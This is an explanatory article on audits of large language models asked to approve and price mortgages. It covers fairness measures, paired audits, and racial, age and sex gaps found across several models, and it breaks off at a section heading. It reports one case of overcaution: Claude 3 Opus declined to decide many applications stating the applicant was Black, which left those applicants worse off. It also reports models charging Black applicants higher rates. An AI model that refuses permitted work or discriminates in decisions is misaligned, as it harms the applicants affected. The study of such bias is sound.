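# Large language models as loan underwriters and what audits reveal about them

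## How a loan is decided and what an audit measures

Underwriting is deciding whether to grant a loan, and on what terms, based on the applicant's finances. Large language models (LLMs), such as the one behind ChatGPT, are trained on large amounts of text and answer written prompts. They will produce a lending decision if prompted, although nobody built them for underwriting. Since 2024, several research groups have written mortgage and credit applications into prompts, told the model to approve, deny or price the loan, and checked whether the answer depended on the applicant's race, sex, name or neighbourhood. Researchers call this kind of check an audit. Mortgages are a convenient test case because the inputs are few and mostly numerical, the law is strict, and the US government publishes what lenders did with millions of real applications.

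### One application

Take an invented applicant who earns $96,000 a year before tax, which is $8,000 a month, and wants to borrow $320,000 to buy a $400,000 house. The lender will look mainly at these numbers:

- The credit score, a summary of how reliably the person has repaid past debts. US scores usually run from 300 to 850, and this applicant has 700.
- The loan-to-value ratio (LTV), the loan divided by the property's value: 320,000 / 400,000 = 80%. If the borrower stops paying and the lender has to sell the house, a low LTV makes it likelier that the sale covers the debt.
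- The debt-to-income ratio (DTI), monthly debt payments divided by monthly income. At 6.5% interest over thirty years the mortgage costs about $2,020 a month. Add $480 for property tax and insurance and $500 for a car loan, and the DTI is 3,000 / 8,000 = 37.5%.

Income matters mostly through the DTI. The same $500 car loan weighs twice as heavily on somebody who earns half as much.

The lender then approves or denies the application and, if it approves, sets an interest rate. Lenders measure small rate differences in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. On this loan, an extra 25 basis points costs about $53 a month, or about $19,000 over thirty years, so an approved applicant can still be disadvantaged. Audits therefore look for both an approval gap between groups, in percentage points, and a rate gap, in basis points.

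Much of the data used in audits comes from records that US lenders must file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA). Lenders reported about 10 million home loan applications for 2023 (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026, *Hidden in the Reasons*). Each record includes the applicant's income, the loan amount, the debt-to-income ratio (DTI), the loan-to-value ratio (LTV), the purpose and type of the loan, and the lender's decision, with one or more standard reason codes if the lender denied the application. Lenders also collect the applicant's race for later checks, but may not use it in the decision. In the 2023 records, lenders denied 16.6% of Black applicants for ordinary home purchase loans and 5.8% of non-Hispanic white applicants. Economists still disagree about the causes of this gap.

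The public HMDA files leave out credit scores. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) added scores of their own choosing to real HMDA applications, which also let them present the same loan with a good score and with a bad one.

### An officer, a formula or a prompt

Traditionally, a loan officer reads the application file. The officer can call the applicant, ask about a gap in employment, and decide that a new job makes up for it. This discretion is useful, but it also leaves room for prejudice.

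A purpose-built scoring system replaces the officer's judgement with a formula fitted to past loans. Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025), in *Accept or Deny?*, use one of the simplest, logistic regression, as their yardstick for LLMs. For a mortgage it would look something like this:

P(repay) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = b₀ + b₁ × score + b₂ × DTI + b₃ × LTV + …

A fitting procedure picks the weights b₀, b₁ and so on that best match who repaid in the past, and the lender approves everyone whose predicted probability of repaying is above a cut-off. The same file always gets the same answer, and anyone with access can read the weights. Outcomes can still differ across groups. Bowen and colleagues cite earlier work in which online lenders' algorithms produced higher rates for marginalised borrowers. But the system's only task is to predict repayment, and its builders can measure how well it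 does that.

An LLM is trained largely to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, rather than to assess loans, and is then tuned to follow instructions and behave acceptably. Somebody has to turn the application into text before the model can process it. Agarwal and colleagues, for example, tell the model to act as a mortgage underwriting assistant. They give it nine possible reasons for denial and eight details of the loan and its neighbourhood, then ask for a decision on one line and reasons on the next.

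Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, restrict the answer further, so that the model can print only A for approve or B for deny. Before it prints anything, an LLM assigns each possible token a number, its logit, and a higher logit makes the token more likely. Tripathy and Buckmann record an approval whenever the logit for A exceeds the logit for B. They also record the margin:

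M = logit(A) − logit(B)

The margin M measures how close the decision was. If changing the name on an application cuts M from 6 to 1, the applicant still gets the loan, so a count of approvals would miss the name's effect.

Any word in the prompt, including the applicant's name, can shift an LLM's logits, and whoever deploys the model has no list showing the weight given to each input. A logistic regression, by contrast, cannot respond to the name if it has no column for it.

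### How far lenders use LLMs

Lenders do not generally let a chatbot decide who gets a loan. Bowen and colleagues say they do not expect financial institutions to use off-the-shelf LLMs for mortgage underwriting, and describe the task as a testbed. Tripathy and Buckmann, both at the Bank of England, write that LLMs are not standard as standalone credit risk models and typically predict less well than established models on tabular data. They see more promise in hybrids, where an LLM extracts information from documents and a conventional model uses it.

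The available adoption figures cover AI of every sort, so they don't measure how many lenders let an LLM decide a loan. Agarwal and colleagues report that 38% of lenders used AI in 2024, and that 63% of those adopters relied on outside vendors' products for document classification, underwriting and risk scoring. These figures combine tasks as different as sorting scanned payslips and scoring a borrower. Bowen and colleagues cite surveys by the Bank of England and the consultancy McKinsey in which 75–80% of firms use AI, with generative models growing fastest, but those surveys cover far more than mortgage lenders.

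The audits therefore mostly test a use that is still hypothetical, in which the model itself decides the loan. They are useful anyway, because a model that sorts documents or drafts a summary for a loan officer also receives the applicant's name and address, and bias in the summary could affect the officer's decision. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-backed companies that buy a large share of US mortgages, apparently expect such uses to grow, since both now require lenders to document and oversee their AI systems.

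### What US lending law forbids

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating an applicant worse because of a protected trait such as race. Disparate impact means applying the same policy to everyone when it harms one group more and the lender has no legitimate business justification for it. A minimum loan of $150,000 might qualify if it shut out buyers in cheaper, mostly Black neighbourhoods without reducing the lender's costs or risk.

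The main statute is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which bars discrimination by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age or income from public assistance. It reaches well beyond mortgages. The summary in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* lists consumer and business credit, and covers everything from the application to the collection of the debt. (The CFPB is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that writes Regulation B, the detailed rules under the Act.)

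Disparate treatment remains illegal under ECOA, but on 22 April 2026 the CFPB issued a final rule that removed the "effects test" from Regulation B and stated that there is no disparate-impact liability under ECOA. According to the CFPB's notice, the rule took effect on 21 July. Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August.

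The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second lawsuit against the rule change on 29 October, as Rouzer (2026) describes in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

Mortgages also fall under the Fair Housing Act, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that people can bring disparate-impact claims under it. In January 2026, the federal housing department, HUD, proposed withdrawing its disparate-impact regulations and leaving the question to judges, as NCSHA's *HUD Proposes Rescission of Disparate Impact Rule* explains. Withdrawing the regulations would not overturn the Court's decision. States also have their own laws. New Jersey adopted a disparate-impact rule, and the Mortgage Bankers Association promptly asked a federal court to strike it down, according to Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association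 sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*.

As of late 2026, the CFPB interprets ECOA as covering only disparate treatment, but for mortgage lenders, the Fair Housing Act and some state laws still cover both disparate treatment and disparate impact.

If an audit finds that an LLM denies an application that states the applicant is Black but approves the same application when it states the applicant is white, that looks like a very clear case of disparate treatment. The case is less clear when the prompt never mentions race and the model reacts to a proxy, a detail such as a name, city, university or neighbourhood that suggests race without stating it. This could be described as indirect disparate treatment or as a neutral input with unequal effects. Under the new rule, the choice of description may determine whether ECOA applies.

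### Three measures of fairness

Researchers need an exact definition of discrimination, and they can choose from several. In these definitions, Ŷ = 1 if the model approves the loan, Y = 1 if the applicant would repay it, A is the applicant's group (1 or 0), and x is the applicant's financial details.

**Same answer for matched pairs.** Changing the group and nothing else never changes the decision:

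Ŷ(x, A = 1) = Ŷ(x, A = 0) for every x

**Statistical parity.** The model approves the same share of each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0)

**Equality of opportunity.** Among people who would repay, the model approves the same share of each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0)

Azime and colleagues use statistical parity and equality of opportunity, with sex as the group. Most of the mortgage audits use matched pairs.

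These three ideas can easily conflict, even though they sound alike. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants from group A would repay, and 60 of 100 from group B would. Three lenders use different rules, but each approves 80 people from group A, including 72 of the 80 who would repay.

| Lender's rule | Approved in group B | Same answer for matched pairs? | Statistical parity? | Equality of opportunity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
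| One credit-score cut-off for everybody | 60, including 54 who would repay | Yes | No (80% v. 60%) | Yes (90% v. 90%) |
| A lower cut-off for group B | 80, including 57 who would repay | No | Yes (80% v. 80%) | No (90% v. 95%) |
| One cut-off for everybody, on years in the present job | 50, including 36 who would repay | Yes | No (80% v. 50%) | No (90% v. 60%) |

The single credit-score cut-off approves fewer people in group B, but a good borrower has the same chance in either group. The lower cut-off for group B equalises approvals by giving two people with identical files different answers, which is disparate treatment. The job-tenure rule gives identical files the same answer but still turns away 40% of group B's good borrowers, compared with 10% of group A's. Disparate-impact law is meant to address this sort of policy, but a matched-pair test would not detect the problem.

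Equality of opportunity is also hard to measure because nobody can observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid the loan. Y is therefore missing for the applicants researchers would most like to know about, so they must either study only granted loans or accept whatever label their dataset carries. Matched pairs don't require Y, which largely explains why auditors like them.

### The paired audit

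Bowen and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's most advanced models, whether it would discriminate in evaluating loan applications, and got the reply that its responses "do not take into account any personal characteristics of individuals". A model can generate that reply whether or not it is true, so finding out how it treats applicants requires sending it applications.

The method comes from field experiments on hiring. In the best-known one, from 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. They randomly assigned each résumé a name common among white Americans or one common among Black Americans, then counted the callbacks. Résumés with white-sounding names received about 50% more. An employer who received the same résumé under two names would have been suspicious, so Bertrand and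 Mullainathan had to use different résumés and compare averages.

An auditor can test an LLM more directly with a paired audit, sending the same application twice with only the signal of group membership changed and comparing the two answers. This works when the model starts each prompt afresh, because it then has no record of the first application. For example, Tripathy and Buckmann built 1,500 pairs that differed only in the applicant's name, using 15 Black-associated and 15 white-associated names. They invented the credit scores, loan-to-value ratios, incomes ($40,000 to $150,000) and loan amounts ($200,000 to $1 million).

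Every pair ends in one of four ways: the model approves both versions, denies both, denies only the minority version or denies only the white version. Suppose that out of 1,000 pairs the model denies only the minority version 60 times and only the white version 20 times. The approval gap is (60 − 20) / 1,000, or 4 percentage points. To see whether that could be luck, Agarwal and colleagues use McNemar's test, which ignores the pairs with matching answers and compares the two lopsided counts. In its usual form the statistic is

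(60 − 20)² / (60 + 20) = 20

and chance alone would push it above 3.84 only about one time in twenty.

In the same table, the decision changed with the signal in 80 of the 1,000 pairs. If 40 of those changes had favored each group, the approval gap would be zero and the test would find nothing, but 80 applicants would still have received a decision that depended on race. Some of those changes may be noise, if the model doesn't always give the same answer to the same prompt. An average gap of zero is therefore a weaker standard than the matched-pairs definition, which requires the same decision in every pair.

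Percentage points are hard to picture, so some audits convert the gap into a credit-score equivalent, which is the change in credit score that would move the model's answer as much as changing the applicant's race does. If 10 more points of credit score raise the approval rate by 2 percentage points, a gap of 4 percentage points is equivalent to 20 points of credit score.

How well the comparison isolates race depends on the signal used. The word "Black" in a prompt signals race and little else, but real underwriting prompts would not contain it. A name is more realistic, but it may also suggest the applicant's age or social class. A neighbourhood signals income as well as race. Agarwal and colleagues therefore pair each minority neighbourhood with a mostly white one in the same metropolitan area whose relative income is within a 10% tolerance. This removes most of the income difference,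 though a small one can remain.

The choice of applications matters just as much, because changing the applicant's race can flip the decision only on a borderline application. If every applicant has a credit score of 800 and a DTI of 15%, a model will probably approve both versions of every pair, even if race affects its decisions on other applications. Agarwal and colleagues start from real applications that lenders had denied. Bowen and colleagues vary the credit score across real applications, while Tripathy and Buckmann invent theirs, with scores as low as 300. Two careful audits of the same model can therefore report different approval gaps, such as 5 points in one of these samples and 10 in another.

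## Audits that state the applicant's race

The most direct kind of paired audit states the applicant's race on the application. Bowen and colleagues ran one on GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 and describe it as the first audit of racial disparities in LLM outputs in finance. They found that leading models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for white applicants with identical finances. In July 2024 the paper was titled *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*. The current version, from August 2025, has "Disparities" instead of "Bias" in its title and the same main finding.

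### Six versions of every loan

Bowen and colleagues randomly selected 1,000 applications for conventional 30-year mortgages on the borrower's main home from the 2022 Home Mortgage Disclosure Act records. Lenders had approved 92% of them, at an average interest rate of 4.98%. The average debt-to-income ratio was 37%, and the average loan-to-value ratio was 83%.

The prompt lists the loan amount, loan-to-value ratio, property value, income, debt-to-income ratio, state and credit score, followed by a line giving the applicant's race. The model must answer with a 1 or 0 for approval and an interest rate between 3% and 10%, in half-point steps. It has to pick a rate even when it denies the loan.

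The researchers wrote six versions of each loan application, combining each of two races with each of three invented credit scores: 640 (fair), 715 (roughly the US average) and 790 (very good). This produced 6,000 prompts. They set the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to zero.

Because the credit scores are invented, some applications must contain odd combinations. For example, an applicant whom a real lender turned down for bad credit may be assigned a score of 790. But real borrowers' credit scores differ by race on average, and here every Black applicant has an otherwise identical white counterpart with the same score. The design also lets the researchers compare the effect of race with the effect of the credit score.

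### The regression

The basic model is

y_im = β_CS × CreditScore_im + β_B × Black_im + φ_i + u_im

where i is one of the 1,000 real loans and m is one of its six versions. The outcome y is either the approval (1 or 0) or the interest rate in percentage points.

- **CreditScore** is the assigned score, in standard deviations from the average of 715. One standard deviation is about 61 points, so 640 becomes −1.22 and 790 becomes +1.22. β_CS is the effect of one standard deviation.
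- **Black** is 1 if the prompt gives the applicant's race as Black and 0 if it gives white. β_B is therefore the gap between the two.
- **φ_i** is a loan fixed effect, a separate constant for each real loan. It absorbs everything that stays the same across the six versions, such as income, DTI, LTV and state.
- **u** is whatever remains.

Every loan appears equally often with each race at each credit score, so the regression coefficient β_B is the difference between the average answer for Black applicants and the average answer for white applicants. GPT-4 Turbo approved about 96% of the white versions and 87% of the Black versions. The regression also measures how precise that difference is and estimates the effect of credit score for comparison.

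### What GPT-4 Turbo recommended

The approval gap was 8.5 percentage points, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 0.5 points. The interest rate gap was 35 basis points, with a standard error of about 1 basis point. Both gaps are too large to be plausibly explained by chance.

To see whether the gap depends on how risky the loan is, Bowen and colleagues add a term that multiplies Black by a measure of credit quality X:

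y_im = β_CS × CreditScore_im + β_B × Black_im + β_BX × (Black_im × X_im) + φ_i + u_im

If β_BX is zero, the gap is the same for everybody. It was not zero. Putting the three credit scores into the fitted equations gives these gaps:

| Credit score | Approval gap (percentage points) | Rate gap (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| 640 | 14 | 49 |
| 715 | 8.5 | 35 |
| 790 | 2.6 | 21 |

High debt had a similar effect. The approval gap was roughly 15 points for an applicant whose debt-to-income ratio was one standard deviation above average (about 47%). A high loan-to-value ratio also widened the gap.

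Bowen and colleagues calculate that a Black borrower with a credit score of 654 and a $334,000 loan would pay 5.88% interest, while a white borrower with an otherwise identical file would pay 5.41%. The difference adds about $35,700 in interest over thirty years.

The paper's appendix qualifies the finding that riskier Black applicants face a larger approval penalty. GPT-4 Turbo approves nearly all safe applications, so race has little room to change those decisions. A logistic regression handles this better because it uses the odds of approval (the chance of approval divided by the chance of denial). In that regression, the Black label multiplies the odds of approval by about 0.31, and the extra penalties for high DTI and high LTV nearly disappear. The extra penalty for a low credit score is statistically significant in only one of the two specifications.

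The same proportional reduction in the odds of approval can produce very different gaps in percentage points. If the model approves 99% of white applicants with a safe profile, multiplying the odds by 0.31 leaves about 97% of Black applicants approved, a gap of 2 points. For a riskier profile with 80% approval, the same multiplication leaves 55%, a gap of 25 points. The gap may therefore have been larger for risky applicants because they were closer to the approval threshold, not because GPT-4 Turbo penalised risky Black applicants more heavily.

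That explanation works less well for interest rates, because the rate gap also grew with risk even though the model could have charged almost anyone more. The choice of scale also doesn't change the outcome for a borderline applicant who loses the loan.

### Race measured in credit-score points

The credit-score equivalent divides the effect of race by the effect of one standard deviation of credit score, then converts the result into points. For GPT-4 Turbo's approvals this is

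(0.085 / 0.043) × 61 ≈ 120 points

Being Black disadvantaged an applicant about as much as a 120-point drop in credit score, most of the difference between the fair score and the very good one.

The 120-point figure is so large partly because GPT-4 Turbo barely used the credit score when approving loans. Raising the score from 640 to 790 increased the approval rate by only about 10 percentage points. Bowen and colleagues describe the 120 points as a drop in a white applicant's score, but they calculate it from a credit score effect of 0.043, which is an average over both races. For white applicants alone the effect is 0.019, which would make the equivalent drop about 270 points, far outside the range they tested. It is safer to conclude that race mattered more than credit score for these approvals than to rely on the exact figure.

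The equivalent for interest rates is much better behaved:

(0.352 / 0.689) × 61 ≈ 31 points

Using the white applicants' figure instead gives 34. For comparison, Bowen and colleagues derive a penalty of 37 points for minority borrowers from estimates that Butler, Mayer and Weston published in 2023 for real car loans. The model's racial penalty on pricing was therefore about as large as one that economists have estimated for human lending.

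### Other ethnic groups, age and sex

A second experiment added Asian and Hispanic applicants, and applications that did not state a race. The unlabelled applications show whether the model marks Black applicants down or white applicants up.

| Race line | Change in approvals (percentage points) | Change in rate (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| White | +0.8 | −5 |
| Asian | −0.1 (not significant) | −6 |
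| Hispanic | −1.2 | +12 |
| Black | −7.7 | +30 |

*All changes are relative to the same application with no race line.*

Almost all of the Black–white gap comes from marking Black applicants down. The researchers' January 2026 slides put the effect for Hispanic applicants at about half the effect for Black applicants. That is right for interest rates if white applicants are the comparison (17 basis points for Hispanic applicants and 35 for Black applicants). For approvals, the ratio is closer to a quarter.

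Other versions of the applications listed the applicant's age or sex instead of race. GPT-4 Turbo approved 70-year-olds 1.6 percentage points less often than 30-year-olds and gave them interest rates 17 basis points higher. The age gap was wider among applicants with low credit scores. The differences for 50-year-olds were in the same direction but much smaller. ECOA covers age too, though a lender might point out that a 70-year-old is unlikely to live through a 30-year mortgage. The model approved women 0.5 percentage points more often than men and gave them rates 0.5 basis points lower, but neither difference was significant.

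Other researchers have found age and sex effects in loan decisions that point in different directions. *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025) reports that some models consistently favour older and male loan applicants. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), five models favoured women in loan decisions. These results can all be correct, since the studies used different models and tasks, but they make it hard to believe that LLMs in general share a bias about older borrowers or women.

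### Eight models, eight gaps

Bowen and colleagues put the same Black and white applications through seven more models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.

| Model | Approved, white (%) | Approved, Black (%) | Rate gap (basis points) | Credit-score equivalent of the rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 97 | 96 | 19 | 16 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 84 | 74 | 24 | 17 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100 | 100 | 7 | 14 |
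| Llama 3 70B | 99 | 99 | 24 | 34 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 74 | 42 | 47 | 32 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 90 | 82 | 37 | 27 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 87 | 87 | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | 96 | 87 | 35 | 31 |

Every model set higher interest rates for Black applicants. The gap in approval rates varied far more between models, from none detectable in GPT-4 to 32 percentage points in the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The two Llama models approved almost everyone, so an audit that counted only approvals would have missed the disparity in their interest rates.

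Newer or larger models were not reliably fairer. The 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo was much fairer than the 2023 version, but GPT-4 Turbo was less fair than the older GPT-4. Opus, the larger of the two Claude models, had a much bigger approval gap than Sonnet.

The average credit-score equivalent for approvals is about 52 points, excluding Llama 3 8B, which approved every application. GPT-4 Turbo's 120 points is therefore the extreme case. For interest rates, Bowen and colleagues report an average of 22 points in their introduction and 24 in their results. Recomputing the average from their coefficients for the eight models gives 22.3, so 22 is the correct figure.

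The approval column does not show that Claude 3 Opus gave a usable answer to nearly all the prompts with white applicants but to only 74% of those with Black applicants, even with up to ten attempts per prompt. With no limit on reply length, it often declined to make a recommendation, citing fair lending law and objecting to "the inclusion of race as a factor", although the prompts with white applicants also stated race.

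The 10-point approval gap for Opus covers only the applications it answered. If missing answers are counted as non-approvals, Opus approved about 55% of the Black applicants and 84% of the white ones. Refusing to decide because of an applicant's race leaves that applicant worse off, even though the refusal can look like caution.

The gaps were wider when Bowen and colleagues repeated the GPT-4 Turbo experiment in July 2024, three months after the original run. The approval gap had grown from 8.5 to 13.5 points and the rate gap from 35 to 44 basis points. A little randomness in the answers made almost no difference to these results. They present the repeat as a robustness check, and the direction of the gaps did hold. But the approval gap grew by more than half, perhaps because OpenAI had changed something behind the interface, and a lender's test from April would have understated the gap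 in July.

### Five models on local machines

In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025), Thomas Cook of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City and Sophia Kazinnik of Stanford ran a similar audit on five open-weight models, whose internal numbers are public, so anyone can download, run and examine them locally. They argue that banks will probably prefer such models because customer data stays in-house. Running a model locally also prevents the vendor from changing it between tests. With the randomness turned off, the same prompt always gives the same answer, so any difference within a pair must come from the race line.

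They simulated 200 applicants by drawing from a multivariate normal distribution. It matched the averages of, and correlations between, age, income, loan amount, LTV, DTI and credit score in real 2019 applications from banks in the Kansas City Fed's district. They threw out three applicants, including at least one aged over 100. The remaining 197 look fairly comfortable financially, with an average income of $122,000 and an average credit score of 745.

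Cook and Kazinnik restricted the output so that the model could only produce an interest rate, or only "yes" or "no" when the question was about approval. This makes refusals impossible, so a model that would have behaved like Claude 3 Opus has to give a number. With the full financial profile and the applicant's race in the prompt, they got these results:

| Model | Average rate gap (basis points) | Profiles where race changed the rate (%) |
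|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32 | 17 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 14 | 23 |
| Command R | 23 | 35 |
| Command R+ | 16 | 42 |

*Positive gaps mean higher rates for Black applicants.*

All five models charged Black applicants more on average. Cook and Kazinnik compare this gap with the 6.5 basis points that Popick (2022) found in real mortgage lending after accounting for similar financial details. The gap was larger than that for every model except the small Llama.

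The two columns should be read together. Race changed the rate for only about one in six applicants in the larger Llama model, yet that model has the biggest average gap. The applicants whose rate did change must therefore have faced a difference of nearly two percentage points on average. Command R+ changed the rate for far more people, but by less than half a point on average. Two lenders could report similar averages while one of them charged a few Black borrowers ruinous rates and the other charged many of them slightly too much. (The shares are approximate. In a later part of the paper, the count for the small Llama model falls from 43 profiles to 24 without an explanation.)

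Cook and Kazinnik's results agree surprisingly well with those of Bowen and colleagues where the two audits overlap. Bowen and colleagues found rate gaps of 7 basis points in Llama 3 8B and 24 in Llama 3 70B, and Cook and Kazinnik found gaps of 5 and 32 in the slightly later Llama 3.1 versions. Both audits found a much larger gap in the larger model, even though they used different applicants and prompts.

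In a much shorter prompt that gave only the applicant's race and credit score, however, Mistral leaned more towards approval for a Black man than for a white man when the score was below 600. The difference disappeared as scores approached 650. Cook and Kazinnik suggest that historical lending practices in the training data might be responsible, but do not test this.

In the same low range, the same model also gave the Black man a higher interest rate, so its answers don't show a simple preference for Black applicants. A lender that followed both answers would make more loans to Black borrowers with poor credit, but at higher interest rates. Whether those loans help the borrowers depends on whether they can keep up the payments.

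Neither audit can show whether this pattern would hold in a realistic application, and both provide the least evidence about the applicants most likely to be refused. The lowest credit score that Bowen and colleagues used was 640, and a score below 600 would be rare among Cook and Kazinnik's 197 profiles. Cook and Kazinnik also report full-profile results only for interest rates, not approvals.

### Would a lender ever put race in the prompt?

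One objection to these audits is that their results would not occur in practice, because a lender with competent legal advice would not include the applicant's race in the prompt.

Bowen and colleagues concede that automated underwriting systems may not have the applicant's race. They argue that stating it isolates the model's response to race itself, and that an explicit label ought to be the easiest kind to ignore, since the models' training text includes the fair lending laws that prohibit using race. If a model is still influenced by race when it is stated outright, there is reason to worry that subtler clues will influence it too. They also repeated the test with names and cities in place of stated race, and found smaller gaps in the same direction.

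An audit that states the applicant's race is a good test of whether a model can follow a simple rule, but a much worse guide to how much harm the model would do in a real lending system.

One reason is that including the applicant's race in the prompt may suggest that it is relevant. Every other item in the list is a legitimate factor, and a model trained to use what is in the prompt might be expected to use race too. This probably explains part of the effect, but not its direction, since nothing in the prompt indicates that Black applicants should do worse, and the label "White" had only a small effect.

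It is also unclear whether stating race produces the largest gap. Cook and Kazinnik describe their set-up as a worst case, and in the GPT-4 Turbo experiments the stated label did have a bigger effect than names or cities. But *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) cites 2024 work by Hofmann and colleagues in which models responded more favourably to an explicit demographic label than to the same information conveyed indirectly. Training a model to handle the word "Black" carefully may not change how it responds to a dialect or a postcode, so a model could pass an audit that states race and still fail one that implies it. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares explicit statements of race with other cues and finds that the conclusions vary with the cue used.

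### Newer models

The models in both audits date from 2023 and 2024, and a lender choosing a model today would be unlikely to start with GPT-4 Turbo. Bowen and colleagues warned that the gaps might persist in later models, since better models in their sample were not consistently fairer. They have not reported testing this, and their January 2026 slides for the American Finance Association's annual meeting repeat the results for the 2024 models.

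Audits of newer models mostly use other signals of race, and their results look quite different:

- Vohra and Ravikiran gave five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, applications for jobs, credit and medical care that differed only in the applicant's name. No gap between groups survived their correction for the number of comparisons. They warn that this may not carry over to race stated explicitly.
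- Tripathy and Buckmann also used names, and found no significant racial gap in the mortgage decisions of Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight Google model.
- *Biases in the Blind Spot* found that Claude Sonnet 4 and QwQ-32B favoured minority loan applicants. Its method keeps only the effects that a model fails to mention in its written reasoning, so a model that openly discussed the applicant's race would not count.
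- Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, sent 24,024 pairs of job applications to each of fourteen models released over three years. Only one model favoured white-sounding names, and the direction of the racial gap reversed between generations.

Unlike most other recent auditors, Agarwal and colleagues still find racial disparities, but they signal race through neighbourhoods and use small open-weight models.

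*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023) explicitly stated age, race and gender in a wide range of decisions, including several about loans. Vohra and Ravikiran list this early audit among those that found favouritism towards women and minorities. Its scenarios were short texts written by a language model, whereas Bowen and colleagues used columns of figures from real applications. The difference in results may therefore depend on the task as much as the date, so it doesn't clearly show that developers have since fixed the problem or overcorrected.

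Separating the two would require running the original mortgage prompt, including the line stating the applicant's race, on a current model. Nobody seems to have published that test, although the paper prints the prompt and the code for sending it, and running 6,000 short prompts is not expensive.

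## Audits that signal race through names, cities and universities

A lender can leave race out of a prompt much more easily than it can leave out the applicant's name and address. The file may also mention a university, and the bank statements contain other people's names. *MortarBench* (2026) reports that those names can affect how a model classifies deposits. Audits that signal race through proxies like these use prompts closer to what a real lender would give a model, but their results are harder to interpret because a name or a city suggests much more about an applicant than race.

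### What else a name conveys

In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) checked what people and models inferred from the thirty names they used to audit hiring, lending and medical decisions. Ten volunteers saw each name without an application. They identified the intended race every time, but also rated the Black-associated names as lower status in 56% of cases and the white-associated names in none. They were also less familiar with the Black-associated names.

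Four LLMs given the same task also identified the intended race every time. One rated 93% of the Black-associated names as lower status, while another rated none of them that way. No model rated any white-associated name as lower status.

If a model approves Emily Walsh and denies Lakisha Washington, it may be responding to race, to presumed social class, or to both. Presumed class ought to matter less in a mortgage application, which states the applicant's income, but a model could still infer things the application leaves out, such as whether the applicant has wealthy parents.

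Names also suggest age and sex. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, had six models fill in blanks by choosing between pairs of first names. Across 300,000 responses, the models preferred names that were white, older, more popular and less stereotypically male, and race had the weakest effect of the four. If the white names in an audit are older or more common than the Black names, the audit could therefore find a gap that has little to do with race.

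A model that prefers a name in a sentence won't necessarily offer a person with that name a cheaper mortgage. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) makes a similar distinction between a model's associations, such as linking a surname to an elite university, and its decisions, which those associations may or may not affect. To find out whether they do, researchers have to put the names on loan applications.

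### Names and cities on the same 1,000 loans

Bowen and colleagues signaled race through names in a test of GPT-4 Turbo, using the same 1,000 loans and three credit scores as in their main experiment. They removed the line stating race and added a name that more than 80% of people in an earlier survey had perceived as Black, or one that more than 80% had perceived as white. They picked the names at random for each loan and credit score.

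In a separate experiment, they gave the applicant's city instead. For each state, they chose the places with the largest and smallest shares of Black residents among those with more than 50,000 residents. Each experiment again produced 6,000 prompts.

| Signal of race | Approval gap (percentage points) | Rate gap (basis points) | Rate gap at a score of 640 | Rate gap at a score of 790 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
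| Stated | 8.5 | 35 | 49 | 21 |
| Name | 1.3 | 10 | 16 | 4 |
| City | 0.3 (not significant) | 6 | 9 | 4 |

*Positive gaps are to the disadvantage of Black applicants, or of applicants from the city with more Black residents. The last two columns come from putting the credit scores into the fitted equations.*

Names had 15% of the effect of stated race on approvals and 29% of its effect on interest rates. On the $320,000 loan described earlier, an extra 10 basis points would cost about $21 a month, or $7,600 over thirty years. That is much less than the penalty for stated race, but a lender could charge it in practice because real applications include names.

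The rate gap is equivalent to a difference of about 8 credit-score points when names signal race and between 5 and 6 when cities do, compared with 31 when race is stated. As before, the disparity was greatest for applicants with low scores. The approval gap for names was nearly 3 percentage points at a score of 640 and had disappeared at 790.

The city result is an average across states, and the paired cities differ in racial makeup much more in some states than in others. In Georgia, the pair was Stonecrest, where 92% of residents are Black, and Alpharetta, where 10% are. In Montana, it was Great Falls, at 1.2%, and Bozeman, at 0.6%. The difference was under 5 percentage points in twelve states, where the city could hardly signal race at all. The effect in states like Georgia may therefore be much larger than the average of 6 basis points. Bowen and colleagues do not report whether the gap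 grew with the difference in Black population, which would have helped show whether race was responsible.

The researchers acknowledge that the names and cities might indicate risk for reasons other than race. Every version of a loan had the same income, debt, property value and credit score, so the model must have inferred any extra risk from something beyond those figures. A lender has good reason to care whether house prices in a city are falling, since the house is its security. It is harder to think of a good reason to charge someone more because of their name.

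Comparing neighbourhoods with similar incomes, as Agarwal and colleagues do, removes part of this problem.

### Howard or Brigham Young

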